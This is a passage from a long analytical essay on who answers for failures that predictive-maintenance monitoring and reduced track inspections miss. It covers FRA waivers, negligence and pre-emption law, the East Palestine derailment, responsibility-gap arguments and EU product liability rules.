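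The railroads can object that this compares the waiver with two inspections plus monitoring, when the legal minimum has been two inspections alone. Two inspections alone miss 16% of all faults, and replacing one of them with monitoring reduces the misses as long as $u$ is below about 37%. Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of baseline. The unions' baseline, which includes monitoring, is better supported, because the FRA found in 2024 that the railroads were already measuring geometry as well as inspecting. But the waiver requires monthly measurement, compared with three times a year in the 2024 proposal, so some lines may get better monitoring than they had before.

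### When checks fail together

These figures, like the earlier sum for a daily sensor, assume that checks fail independently. They don't, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose an inspector misses 10% of the easy half of faults and 70% of the hard half, which is still 40% on average. Two inspections then miss 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall instead of 16%. Suppose the monitoring also does worse on the hard faults, missing 9% of them and 1% of the easy ones, which is still 5% on average. The shares that escape are then as follows.

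| Fault | Errors | Two inspections | One inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring can sense it | Independent | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Monitoring can sense it | Same faults hard for every check | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Monitoring cannot sense it | Independent | 16% | 40% |
| Monitoring cannot sense it | Same faults hard for both inspections | 25% | 40% |

An inspector who overlooked a fine crack on Monday will probably overlook it again on Thursday. The true figures are therefore likely to be worse than the simple sums, especially for the arrangement with more checks, and dropping Thursday's inspection loses less than those sums imply. An instrument that works in a different way may catch more than a second look by the same person.

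Workload can also affect every visit an inspector makes. In September 2021, an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers. *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, found that a combination of track conditions caused the derailment. The inspector's workload had probably prevented a timely walking inspection, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NTSB blames poor track conditions for fatal 2021 Amtrak derailment* (2023). Requiring more visits from the same overworked inspector might not have helped.

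Opponents of the petition often cite this accident because the board wrote that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The board also found that a locomotive with an existing monitoring system could have identified the deteriorating track if it had passed that day. According to FreightWaves' *NTSB*, a news report on the findings, the board wanted railways such as BNSF to run automated inspections more often. The Joplin accident therefore supports using both methods, not relying on inspectors alone.

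Commercial pressure can affect both inspectors and machines. Keller said BNSF did not train its cameras to find load-bearing defects because of the speed restrictions. Murphy reports that the FRA found in 2024 that BNSF's inspectors seemed reluctant to report conditions that required such restrictions, and that load-bearing defects were often missing from their reports. BNSF says it has since changed how it evaluates inspectors. If inspectors and cameras both leave out a defect because reporting it would slow the trains, adding more of either will not catch it. Inspectors could also miss the same defects as the machines if they trust the instruments and look less carefully at track that a machine has just passed.

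### Sending inspectors where the data point

The railroads reply that every inspection counts as equally useful in these calculations. An hour spent inspecting switches and rail joints may well prevent more derailments than an hour on plain track that a colleague checked three days earlier.

The gain has to be large, though. Suppose a railroad drops one of the two inspections everywhere and spends the hours on its riskiest places, so thoroughly that it catches every fault there. Elsewhere, the remaining inspection still misses 40% of the faults that the instruments cannot sense. The overall share missed stays below the original 16% only if the riskiest places contain more than 60% of those faults, or more than about 38% if some faults are hard for every inspector to find, as in the table. Switches and joints might contain that many. But the railroad has to choose the riskiest places from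 experience and past records, because the instruments cannot show where the faults they miss are.

The hours railroads save also need to go back into inspection. Roy Morrison, BMWED's safety director, told FreightWaves that railroads might instead give each inspector a territory three to four times larger. The waiver does not require railroads to redeploy the saved hours, but it does require them to report the date, place and, when practicable, the reason for each visual inspection, including extra ones that an inspector initiates. The FRA should therefore be able to see whether targeted inspections increase.

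The early reports cannot yet show whether fewer inspections have led to more missed faults. BMWED counts three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month but does not give their causes. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports two derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after the waiver took effect there in August, but the railroad says it has not reduced visual inspections in that region. BNSF reported that its instruments left more than 1,000 miles untested in the first month. On any of those miles where BNSF had cut visual inspections, the one remaining weekly inspection would have been the only regular check for geometry defects and everything else.

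## The case for holding the operator answerable

Some failures will get past any mix of instruments and inspectors, and someone then has to answer for the result. Transport law starts by holding the airline or railroad that runs the equipment responsible for its condition, even if it hires another company to maintain it. On this view, the same applies when the operator buys a forecast. If a supplier's model misses a failing bearing, the airline answers to its passengers and its regulator much as it would if its own mechanic had missed it, though it can try to recover its costs from the supplier afterwards.

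The operator decides each day whether the equipment runs and can stop it faster than anyone else. The operator also accepts or changes the alarm threshold and decides how many inspections to keep above the legal minimum. If buying a forecast transferred the operator's duty to the vendor, the operator would have a reason to choose the vendor that promised to take the most blame. Holding the operator answerable also helps injured people, who can claim from one known company without having to work out whether the sensor, the software or the mechanic failed.

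### Airlines and the people who sign for them

US regulations make each airline "primarily responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft, including engines and parts. Under eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, an airline keeps this responsibility when it contracts out maintenance. The airline must be directly in charge of a contractor's scheduled and essential work and make the contractor follow the airline's own manual. It must also keep checking whether its maintenance programme works and correct any deficiency, even if another company carries it out. Charter operators, including those that fly helicopters, have the same primary responsibility under eCFR's *Responsibility for airworthiness*.

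A company that only sends alerts may not count as a maintenance contractor, because the definition covers those who perform maintenance. This does not excuse the airline, because its own programme is deficient if it relies on a poor forecast.

Rules already require a special maintenance programme, including engine condition monitoring, for twin-engine airliners that fly far from any diversion airport, for instance over an ocean. The airline must specify which quantities it records, how it analyses them and how it acts on the results. It must also track how often engines shut down in flight. If the 12-month average exceeds a limit, which is 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours on the longest routes, the airline must review its operations and report to the Federal Aviation Administration within 30 days. This rate includes engines that failed without warning, so it helps check for missed failures, which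 a count of accepted alerts would leave out.

Individuals answer for less than the operator does. After maintenance on a US airliner, an authorised mechanic signs a release certifying that the work followed the airline's manual and that "no known condition exists" that would make the aircraft unairworthy. The mechanic vouches for the aircraft's safety only with respect to that work, so someone who changes a tyre does not vouch for an engine bearing that only a model has assessed. The airline is responsible for the bearing even if no mechanic has signed for it.

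European rules separate the two roles more formally. A licensed airline must be approved as a continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) or share a CAMO with other airlines in its group. The CAMO decides what maintenance each aircraft needs and when, while an approved maintenance organisation does the work and signs for it. A decision to trust a forecast and postpone a check therefore belongs to the CAMO, which must name an accountable manager with the authority to pay for the necessary work.

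Passengers on international flights have a still simpler claim. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable for up to roughly $200,000 in damages (151,880 special drawing rights, an international currency unit) for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, even if it was not at fault. It can avoid liability above that amount only by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party alone was to blame. An airline that had dropped an inspection because of a supplier's forecast would struggle to show that the supplier alone was to blame.

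### Railways and the meaning of notice

Freight wagons often belong to one company and travel in another's trains, so the European Union's 2016 railway safety directive requires every vehicle to have a named entity in charge of maintenance. This may be the train company, the wagon's owner or a specialist firm. The entity can contract out repairs, maintenance scheduling and even the writing of maintenance instructions, but not the management function that supervises all three. If it buys wheel-bearing forecasts, it still has to judge whether they are good enough to rely on.

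US track law is more lenient toward the operator. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) enforces its other regulations through strict liability, so a railroad can break them without knowing it, but a track owner breaks the track rules only if it "knows or has notice" that the track does not comply. CustomsMobile, a site that reprints regulations, still carried that wording in February 2026. According to the FRA's *Track and Rail and Infrastructure Integrity Compliance Manual* (2018), since replaced by a newer edition, an owner with that knowledge or notice must repair the track, slow the trains, stop using the line, or run trains under the authority of an experienced supervisor. If the owner has leased the line out, the agency can penalise the owner, the company running it, or both.

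The Federal Railroad Administration defended this standard when it revised the track rules in 1998, on the grounds that railroads maintained about 200,000 miles of track and many defects appeared suddenly in remote places where even a careful inspector could not keep up. The track workers' union wanted strict liability, arguing that the existing rule encouraged railroads to under-report defects and gave them no reason to avoid overloading their inspectors. The agency kept the rule but did not accept ignorance as an excuse in every case. If a defect, such as a break covered in rust, must have existed at the last required inspection and reasonable care would have found it, the railroad has "constructive knowledge" and the agency can cite it.

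That test depends on how often the law requires an inspection. With two inspections a week, a break can go at most a few days before the railroad is deemed to have known about it. With one, it can go almost a week, and under the twice-monthly schedule that the railroads first requested, it could go about two weeks. A waiver of inspections therefore also reduces the number of defects for which a railroad is answerable, unless the instruments' readings count as knowledge.

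It is unclear whether sensor records count as notice of a defect, because a sensor can record a defect that nobody has seen. FRA inspectors have long used a railroad's own inspection records as proof of notice. This made sense when an inspector wrote the record and so had seen the defect. But a geometry car might record a wide gauge at two in the morning, and nobody might open the file until the next afternoon.

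If notice begins when the instrument records a defect, the railroad is answerable for readings that nobody has had time to check, including false ones, and has a reason to measure less. Starting notice when a person confirms the defect lets the railroad gain time by reviewing the data slowly. Existing rules generally favor confirmation. For automated inspection of concrete ties, the Code of Federal Regulations gives railroads 48 hours to check each reported defect on the ground and applies all the track rules to the defects that staff confirm. Under the 2025 waiver, the clock also starts when a qualified employee validates the data. Titus (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada*, proposed that railroads act "immediately upon detection" whatever method found the defect. That would stop railroads from gaining time through slow review, though lawyers could still argue about whether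 an instrument detects a defect when it records the measurement or when the software flags it.

Constructive knowledge is a better standard than either extreme. A regulator could ask when a careful railroad would have read the data, and treat the railroad as knowing what the data showed from then on. The railroad would have notice of a file it left unopened for two weeks, but not of one that arrived ten minutes before the derailment.

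However, no definition of notice covers a forecast of a defect that does not yet exist. Suppose three monthly runs measure the gauge at one place as 57.0, 57.2 and 57.4 inches, on track where the limit is 57.5. If the trend continues, the next reading will be 57.6. The railroad can predict a defect within a month from its own data, but every reading so far is legal, so there is no violation to have notice of. Similarly, wear on concrete ties between three-eighths and half an inch deep appears in the report as an "alert", but only wear of half an inch or more is a defect. The FRA tells its inspectors in its manual that a combination of conditions can be dangerous even if each is within the limits. For most such combinations, however, inspectors can only explain the hazard to the railroad and urge it to act, or refer the matter to a specialist.

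### Negligence for ignoring a forecast, and for not having one

Courts can go further than the track rules. In a negligence claim, the injured person tries to show that the company took less care than a reasonable one would have, and a forecast that the company ignored is useful evidence of that. Judge Learned Hand reduced the test to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is the same inequality, $pL > C$, that determines when a maintenance check is worth making. Suppose the bearing in the earlier example did fail, though its 0.9% chance of failing was too low to trigger an alert. The claimant's lawyer would find that figure in the operator's files and could use it as $p$ in the formula.

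An operator can also be negligent for having no forecast at all. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving storm warnings by radio, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that this was no excuse, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The tugs' owner shared liability with the owner of the barges, which were unseaworthy.

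The radio sets in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap in 1928, and the weather warnings clearly helped. The case for a monitoring system is often harder to prove. Suppose a system costs $50,000 a year and is meant to prevent a $10 million failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If it cuts the chance to 0.4%, it saves $60,000 a year on average, and an operator that refuses it is negligent by Hand's formula. If it cuts the chance only to 0.7%, it saves $30,000, and the operator can reasonably decline. Few operators have seen enough failures to tell which of these systems they are being offered. The case is therefore a much stronger argument against operators that lack well-tested instruments, such as track geometry cars, than against those that decline a new learned model.

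The same reasoning applies to an operator that trusts a forecast and drops a check. A court would ask what evidence the operator had about the system's misses. Because failures are rare, neither a maker's assurance of high accuracy nor a short run of caught failures would be strong evidence.

### When federal approval blocks the claim

In US rail cases, federal law can stop a negligence claim before it reaches a jury. The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 aims for uniform national rules, so a federal regulation overrides, or pre-empts, state law on the same subject. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), the Supreme Court barred a widow's claim that a train was going too fast for a crossing, because the train was below the federal speed limit.

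Pre-emption has also blocked claims about track inspection. In January 2002, a Canadian Pacific train derailed near Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of ammonia that killed one man and injured hundreds. Federal courts rejected residents' claims that the railroad had inspected its track negligently, holding that federal inspection rules covered the subject. Congress responded in 2007 with an amendment that applied back to the date of the accident. People can now sue under state law if a railroad violated a federal standard or a plan of its own that a federal regulation required.

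The amendment makes the wording of a waiver very important. Suppose a fastening fails on a line where the FRA has approved one visual inspection a week, and a second would probably have found the defect. The railroad would argue that it met the standard of care set by the federal government. A claim that it should have inspected twice would probably fail, but a claim that it skipped a monthly measurement required by the waiver would probably survive, because it alleges a breach of a federal order. The result is harder to predict if the railroad took the measurement but read it carelessly, or decided not to train its cameras to find a dangerous defect. A court would have to decide whether the federal rules cover that conduct. The waiver is only a year old, and there appears to be no appellate ruling on a defect missed under it.

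There is a good argument for pre-emption, since a railroad that crosses 20 states cannot follow inspection schedules set by juries in each of them. But pre-emption weakens the claim that the operator always answers. If the operator followed an approved schedule, the injured person may have no one to sue for the decision to inspect less often. The regulator that approved the schedule is unlikely to pay either, because the law on claims against the US government excludes most discretionary policy decisions. The fairest way to limit the problem is for regulators to allow fewer inspections only under conditions specific enough for a court to tell whether the railroad broke them.

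### Who paid after East Palestine

The 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, is the largest recent test of who pays when monitoring misses a failure. A wheel bearing overheated on a Norfolk Southern freight train, and trackside detectors recorded the rising temperature but did not trigger an alarm until just before the derailment. The detectors used fixed temperature thresholds, not a learned model. No federal rule set those thresholds, so the railroad had no federal alarm standard to cite in its defence.

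Norfolk Southern agreed to pay residents and businesses $600 million in a class-action settlement. By early 2025 the company expected the derailment to cost nearly $2.2 billion, about half of it for legal costs and settlements, according to Value The Markets' *Norfolk Southern CEO optimistic about 2025 after solid fourth quarter*. Insurers were to cover at least $751 million, about a third of the total.

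The railroad tried to make two other companies help pay for the cleanup. The bearing was on a car owned by GATX, a railcar leasing company, and OxyVinyls had made the vinyl chloride that officials later burned. A federal judge rejected the attempt in March 2024, according to Fortune (2024), which also reported GATX's view that a railroad is responsible for safely carrying "all cars and commodities" on its lines.

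The railroad then sought contributions to the $600 million settlement. It told a jury that GATX had neglected the car after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when floodwater surrounded it and could have damaged the bearings. GATX replied that it had followed the rules for maintaining its cars, and that even if the flood had done damage, the railroad should have spotted the problem, repaired it and sent GATX the bill. The jury cleared GATX in April 2025 (Funk, 2025, *Norfolk Southern alone should pay for $600 million settlement*). OxyVinyls had settled with the railroad a week earlier on undisclosed terms.

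These results fit the view that whoever runs the equipment answers for it, but they do not establish it as a general rule. The jury decided only whether GATX owed a share. Norfolk Southern had already settled with the residents, so no jury ruled on whether it should have acted on the rising temperatures. Some of the cost came from decisions after the derailment. The National Transportation Safety Board found that burning the vinyl chloride was unnecessary, and that the railroad had not passed on the views of OxyVinyls' experts to the officials who decided on the burn. No claim against the maker of the detectors appears in the published accounts of these cases. The railroad had chosen its own alarm thresholds, which would have made such a claim difficult.

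Payment has been slow and incomplete, even with one clearly identified company to pay. *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (Hurt, 2026) describes delays to the residents' settlement and payouts lower than they expected. In September 2026, a federal judge was withholding approval of a $310 million agreement between the railroad and the government over cleanup costs, penalties and health monitoring because he wanted to review new evidence of contaminated soil, according to *Norfolk Southern issues far from resolved* (Altoona Mirror, 2026). The local school board is suing over lost tax revenue (Law360, *Norfolk Southern Wants Out Of East Palestine Derailment Suit*). In a separate suit, investors allege that the company misled them about safety (Law360, *Norfolk Southern Says Precedent Undermines Derailment Suit*).

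Congress may also change the law. The Railway Safety Act, which senators drafted after the accident, originally called for federal rules on trackside detectors. In May 2026, a House committee added a version of the bill to a larger transport package. If such rules set an alarm temperature, detectors might warn earlier, and a railroad that followed the rules would have a pre-emption defence that Norfolk Southern did not have.

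### Does a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a deeper objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it or could have known what it would do. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn from experience after they leave the factory, because their makers did not write the rules they follow and their users cannot predict the results. He concluded that if nobody has enough control over what such a machine does, holding anyone responsible for it is unjust, and society has to give up these machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

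A fixed alarm threshold does not create the responsibility gap Matthias describes, because a person chose the number. A learned maintenance model comes closer to creating one, since even its designers may be unable to explain why it gave one bearing a low score. But the operator still decides whether to install the model, when to accept an update, how to use its output and, within the law, which inspections to drop. It can be responsible for relying on the model even if nobody could have predicted a particular miss. If it cannot find out how often the model misses failures, it has a reason to keep inspecting, and it can be held answerable for choosing to stop.

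Matthias's objection is stronger against individual blame than against liability. The law often makes companies pay without proof that anyone was at fault, as the Montreal Convention does, so it can compensate victims whether or not there is a gap in moral responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), point out that people also want an explanation, and someone to take responsibility for preventing the next accident. An operator can pay for the damage without providing either, and if it cannot explain why its model gave no warning, it will struggle to show that it has fixed the cause.

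### When blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to the controls of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, when much of the early blame fell on control-room staff. They thought a relief valve had closed because a panel light had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open.

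In 2018, an Uber test car that used a learned system killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television show on a phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. The National Transportation Safety Board also criticised the company's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers.

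A maintenance technician can easily be blamed for a failure that other people's decisions helped cause. When the alarm threshold is low, nearly every check finds a sound machine. A technician with too little time will learn to reject some alerts, and will eventually reject a correct one. The log will show the technician's name beside that decision, but not who chose the threshold, cut the staff or cancelled the scheduled inspection that would have found the fault. Requiring a person to approve each forecast can make this worse if that person has neither the time nor the information to disagree. The National Academies observe that medical imaging software commonly leaves a doctor responsible for the patient's safety. They consider this generally inconsistent with safety-critical engineering, where safety should not depend on a person stepping in.

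Elish's argument does not count against operator responsibility if the operator is the company, because Elish uses "operator" to mean the person at the controls. Unlike a technician, a company can change the alarm threshold and hire more staff. Prosecutors held the company responsible for the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in northern England. A track supervisor had missed a scheduled inspection of a set of points five days before a train derailed on them, killing a passenger. Prosecutors charged Network Rail, the track owner, but not the supervisor, and a court fined the company £4 million in 2012.

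Fining the company has weaknesses too. Network Rail depended heavily on public money, so taxpayers bore much of the cost, and no individual manager had to answer in court for how the company organised its inspections. Italian prosecutors, by contrast, charged many individuals after a wagon's axle broke at Viareggio in 2009, causing a gas explosion that killed 32 people. A court convicted 23 people in 2017, from staff of the workshop that had checked the axle to the former head of the state railway group, although later appeals cut sentences and time limits ended some charges. Prosecuting senior managers as well as workshop staff at least puts pressure on people who control budgets, but it may make everyone below them afraid to admit a mistake.

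European aviation law tries to reduce that fear through what it calls "just culture". Under a 2014 regulation on reporting safety incidents, employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes that they report, or for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience. The protection does not cover gross negligence or deliberate violations. US railroads have a voluntary counterpart, a confidential system for reporting close calls, which Norfolk Southern joined on a trial basis after East Palestine.

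This kind of protection matters more when a company relies on forecasts. A technician who finds a cracked bearing that the model had rated healthy, or who realises that they dismissed a real warning, knows about a miss that the alert statistics don't record. If they could be fired for reporting it, the company will probably not hear about it until the next bearing fails. But the protection covers only the person who reports. A railroad that learns of a track defect from an employee has notice of it and must act, so it still has a reason not to ask too many questions.

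## The case for holding the maker of the forecast answerable

The maker of a predictive maintenance model can compare a missed failure with others across all its customers, retrain the model and send everyone the correction, whereas an operator that discovers a miss learns about one machine. The maker also chose the training data, usually set the default alarm threshold and decided what accuracy to advertise. On this view, because it made those choices, the maker should bear the loss when the forecast misses a failure.

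Holding the maker answerable does not release the operator, so an injured passenger can still claim from the airline. The dispute is over whether the passenger can also sue the maker, and whether the airline can recover from the maker what it pays.

The best argument for holding makers answerable is that they have information operators lack. Suppose ten airlines have each seen three failures of the same type of bearing. No airline can tell from three failures whether the model misses one in ten. The maker has all 30 records, which is just enough to rule out that miss rate if the model warned every time. If the airlines bear all the losses, the maker has little reason to count the misses and even less to publish the result. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, call the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider" and argue that it should pay. That party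 is the maker if the training data lacked examples of the fault, and the operator if a correct alert expired in its maintenance queue.

The National Academies want a publicly funded, independent body to collect reports of incidents in which a machine-learning system misread its surroundings. The body would publish its analysis, and a separate process would enforce upgrades. Until such a body exists, a lawsuit may be the only way to force a maker to open its records.

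### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. The injured person must show that the product was defective, but not always that the maker was careless. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

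For a maintenance forecast, the alternative design might be another sensor, more varied training data or a lower warning threshold. The threshold is the easiest to argue about. If a check is worth making once the risk of failure reaches one in 5,000, but the maker's system warns only at one in 100, the claimant can point to a better design that costs almost nothing to build. The maker will reply that the operator could have changed the setting, or that a lower one would have produced too many false alarms. The claimant must also show that the alternative would have flagged this bearing early enough for the operator to act, and that the operator would have done so.

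To win a claim for failure to warn, the claimant has to show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk, that its instructions to customers did not deal with it adequately, and that better instructions would have prevented the harm. Makers can often defend themselves by pointing to a line in the manual that says the system does not replace inspection. Courts also tend to expect professional buyers to know the obvious limits of their equipment, and every airline knows that monitoring can miss faults.

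The claim against the maker is much stronger if it knew of a specific gap in its forecasts and did not disclose it. Boeing's engineers did disclose one, publishing that they do not expect useful alerts for the redesigned 737 MAX valve until the aircraft transmits more data. An airline unaware of this may take the lack of alerts as a sign that the valve is sound, when it could otherwise keep checking it.

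It is also unsettled whether a forecast is a product, rather than a service or advice. The closest precedents in aviation concern charts. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against Jeppesen, a chart publisher, after a cargo plane crashed in Alaska. Jeppesen had accurately reproduced a landing procedure that the government had designed badly, and the court still held it liable for a defective product. On that reasoning, a forecast's maker could not escape liability simply by showing that its model had correctly processed someone else's bad data. But in 1991 the same court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers were poisoned. Much may therefore depend on whether a judge sees a forecast as a technical tool, like a chart, or as information, like a book.

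Federal law may block the claim for some equipment. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal locomotive law pre-empts state claims about the design of locomotive parts and missing warnings. That would probably protect the maker of a monitor built into a locomotive. Aircraft suppliers have less protection, because a federal appeals court held in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016) that aviation law does not generally pre-empt state claims about product design.

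### Why one miss is weak evidence of a defect

Unlike a brake that does nothing when the driver presses the pedal, a forecast that gave a bearing a one in 10,000 chance of failing is not shown to be wrong when the bearing fails. If the forecast were right, about one in 10,000 such bearings would still be expected to fail.

The problem remains even for a system that only warns or stays silent. Suppose a sound version of a monitoring system misses 5% of failures, a defective version misses 25%, and one installed system in ten is defective. After a single missed failure, the probability that the system was defective is

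$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 36\%.$$

The miss has more than tripled the probability that the system is unsound, but the system is still more likely to be sound. If it misses two failures out of two, that probability rises to about 74%, provided the misses are independent. The claimant therefore needs the system's record over many failures, which the maker has and the claimant does not. Courts can order a maker to produce this record, but many makers may never have compiled one, since Boeing's engineers propose computing recall only for their weakest alerts.

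### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if no one proves they were at fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, and that the directive now establishes that it is, even when it runs in the cloud.

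The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith. Monitoring systems already in use stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially changes one may bring it under the new rules.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is the obvious example. This rule also seems to cover a monitor built to catch cracks in a helicopter's gearbox, but not a tool an airline buys to reduce delays, even if both use the same model. Makers therefore have a reason to market their forecasts as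 a way to save money rather than to prevent damage.

The directive also helps claimants with proof. The law firm Covington (2025), in a summary it updated in August 2026, lists three presumptions that a court may apply:

- The product was defective, if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.
- The defect caused the damage, if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
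- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, or both, if the claimant faces excessive technical difficulty and shows that the point is likely.

A missed failure seldom looks like an obvious malfunction, because a system that overlooks a cracked bearing behaves exactly like one monitoring a sound bearing. Claimants will therefore mostly need the third presumption. A case involving a learned model should easily meet its test of technical difficulty, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, and the 36% in the example above would not be enough. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the difficulty test, which may conflict with the directive.

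Disclosure may matter more than the presumptions. Courts can order a maker to hand over relevant evidence and, according to Reed Smith, to present it in an understandable form, which may mean compiling records. A maker that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective. A claimant could therefore ask for the most important number, which is how many failures the model missed across all its customers.

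The directive also makes a maker liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product is still under its control, including defects it causes or fails to fix through updates. If a maker hosts a model and the model's accuracy drifts, the maker can't defend itself by showing that the model worked on the day of the sale. Most countries let a maker escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though Finland's draft does not. That defence looks weak when a model misses a failure that was absent from its training data, because engineers have long known that this can happen.

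If a defect and the operator's carelessness together cause an accident, the maker still owes the injured person full compensation and has to recover the operator's share separately. The maker cannot limit this liability by contract. Operators may also be liable under these rules. A railroad that builds a model for its own use counts as the model's manufacturer, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control can become liable in the same way. Retraining a bought model on new data might count as a substantial modification, but adjusting a threshold that the maker designed to be adjustable probably would not.

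### Who the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of their private data. It does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or a company's lost income. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly states that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people even when they are not at fault, but not for lost money.

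Most missed failures injure nobody. They stop a production line, ruin an engine or cancel a flight, and the directive gives the operator no claim for any of those losses. US law has a similar gap. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines after the turbines broke down. The Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer cannot use product liability to recover when a product damages only itself, and must rely on its contract. An operator that bought its monitoring system separately has a better argument, because it can claim that a defect in that system damaged a different product, the engine. It would usually still have to rely on its contract to recover lost income alone.

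The directive binds companies only through national laws, which each of the 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Portugal. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry's draft as of 4 December. Where a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, so for a while an injured passenger's chances may depend on where the claim is heard.

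### The AI Act and the liability law that Europe dropped

The EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, test their systems and state their accuracy in the instructions. The act does not itself provide compensation, but it could help people who claim under the directive, because a court may presume a product defective if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

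Those duties have not yet started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act itself, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

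The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The revised text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, but includes systems whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Maintenance forecasting software may fall into either legal category. While inspectors still check a bearing, a model that misses a fault usually costs only money. If the operator stops inspecting because it trusts the model, the same miss could kill someone. The software's legal category might depend on a customer's decision that the maker knows nothing about. It is also unclear whether a miss within the model's normal error rate counts as a "malfunction".

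Most of the act's duties will not apply directly to aircraft, trains and factory machinery. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the group of products regulated mainly through their own safety laws, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. In aviation and rail, lawmakers must take the act's requirements into account when they write new rules for AI safety components, but the act sets no deadline for those rules. The maker of an airline's maintenance model will therefore answer mainly to aviation regulators.

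In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive covered claims based on fault and would, in some cases, have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Unlike the product liability directive, it would have helped businesses as well as individuals, so an airline suing the supplier of its forecasts might have benefited.

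The European Parliament argued in October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, also argued for a new law in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Kokalari's argument is unconvincing in the case of missed failures, because the AI Act gives operators no right to claim for their losses and the Act's main duties barely apply directly to transport.

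### What supply contracts do

That leaves the contract, which usually favours the maker. Foley's *AI Predictive Maintenance in the Manufacturing and Supply Chains*, advice from a law firm to car-parts suppliers, describes a typical dispute. A vendor promises "95% accuracy". Six months later, the model fails to flag a worn bearing in a welding robot, the line stops, and deliveries to the carmaker are 36 hours late. The carmaker charges penalties, but the vendor's contract limits its liability to the subscription fees, which are a fraction of the penalties alone. Nearly every software contract also excludes indirect losses, which make up most of what a missed failure costs a factory.

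The scenario is hypothetical, and Foley sells advice on such contracts, but the terms it describes are standard for software. The vendor can also argue that the customer's sensors supplied bad data, or that staff mishandled an ambiguous alert. The promise of 95% accuracy may not help the customer, since even a model that never warns can be 95% accurate when failures are rare.

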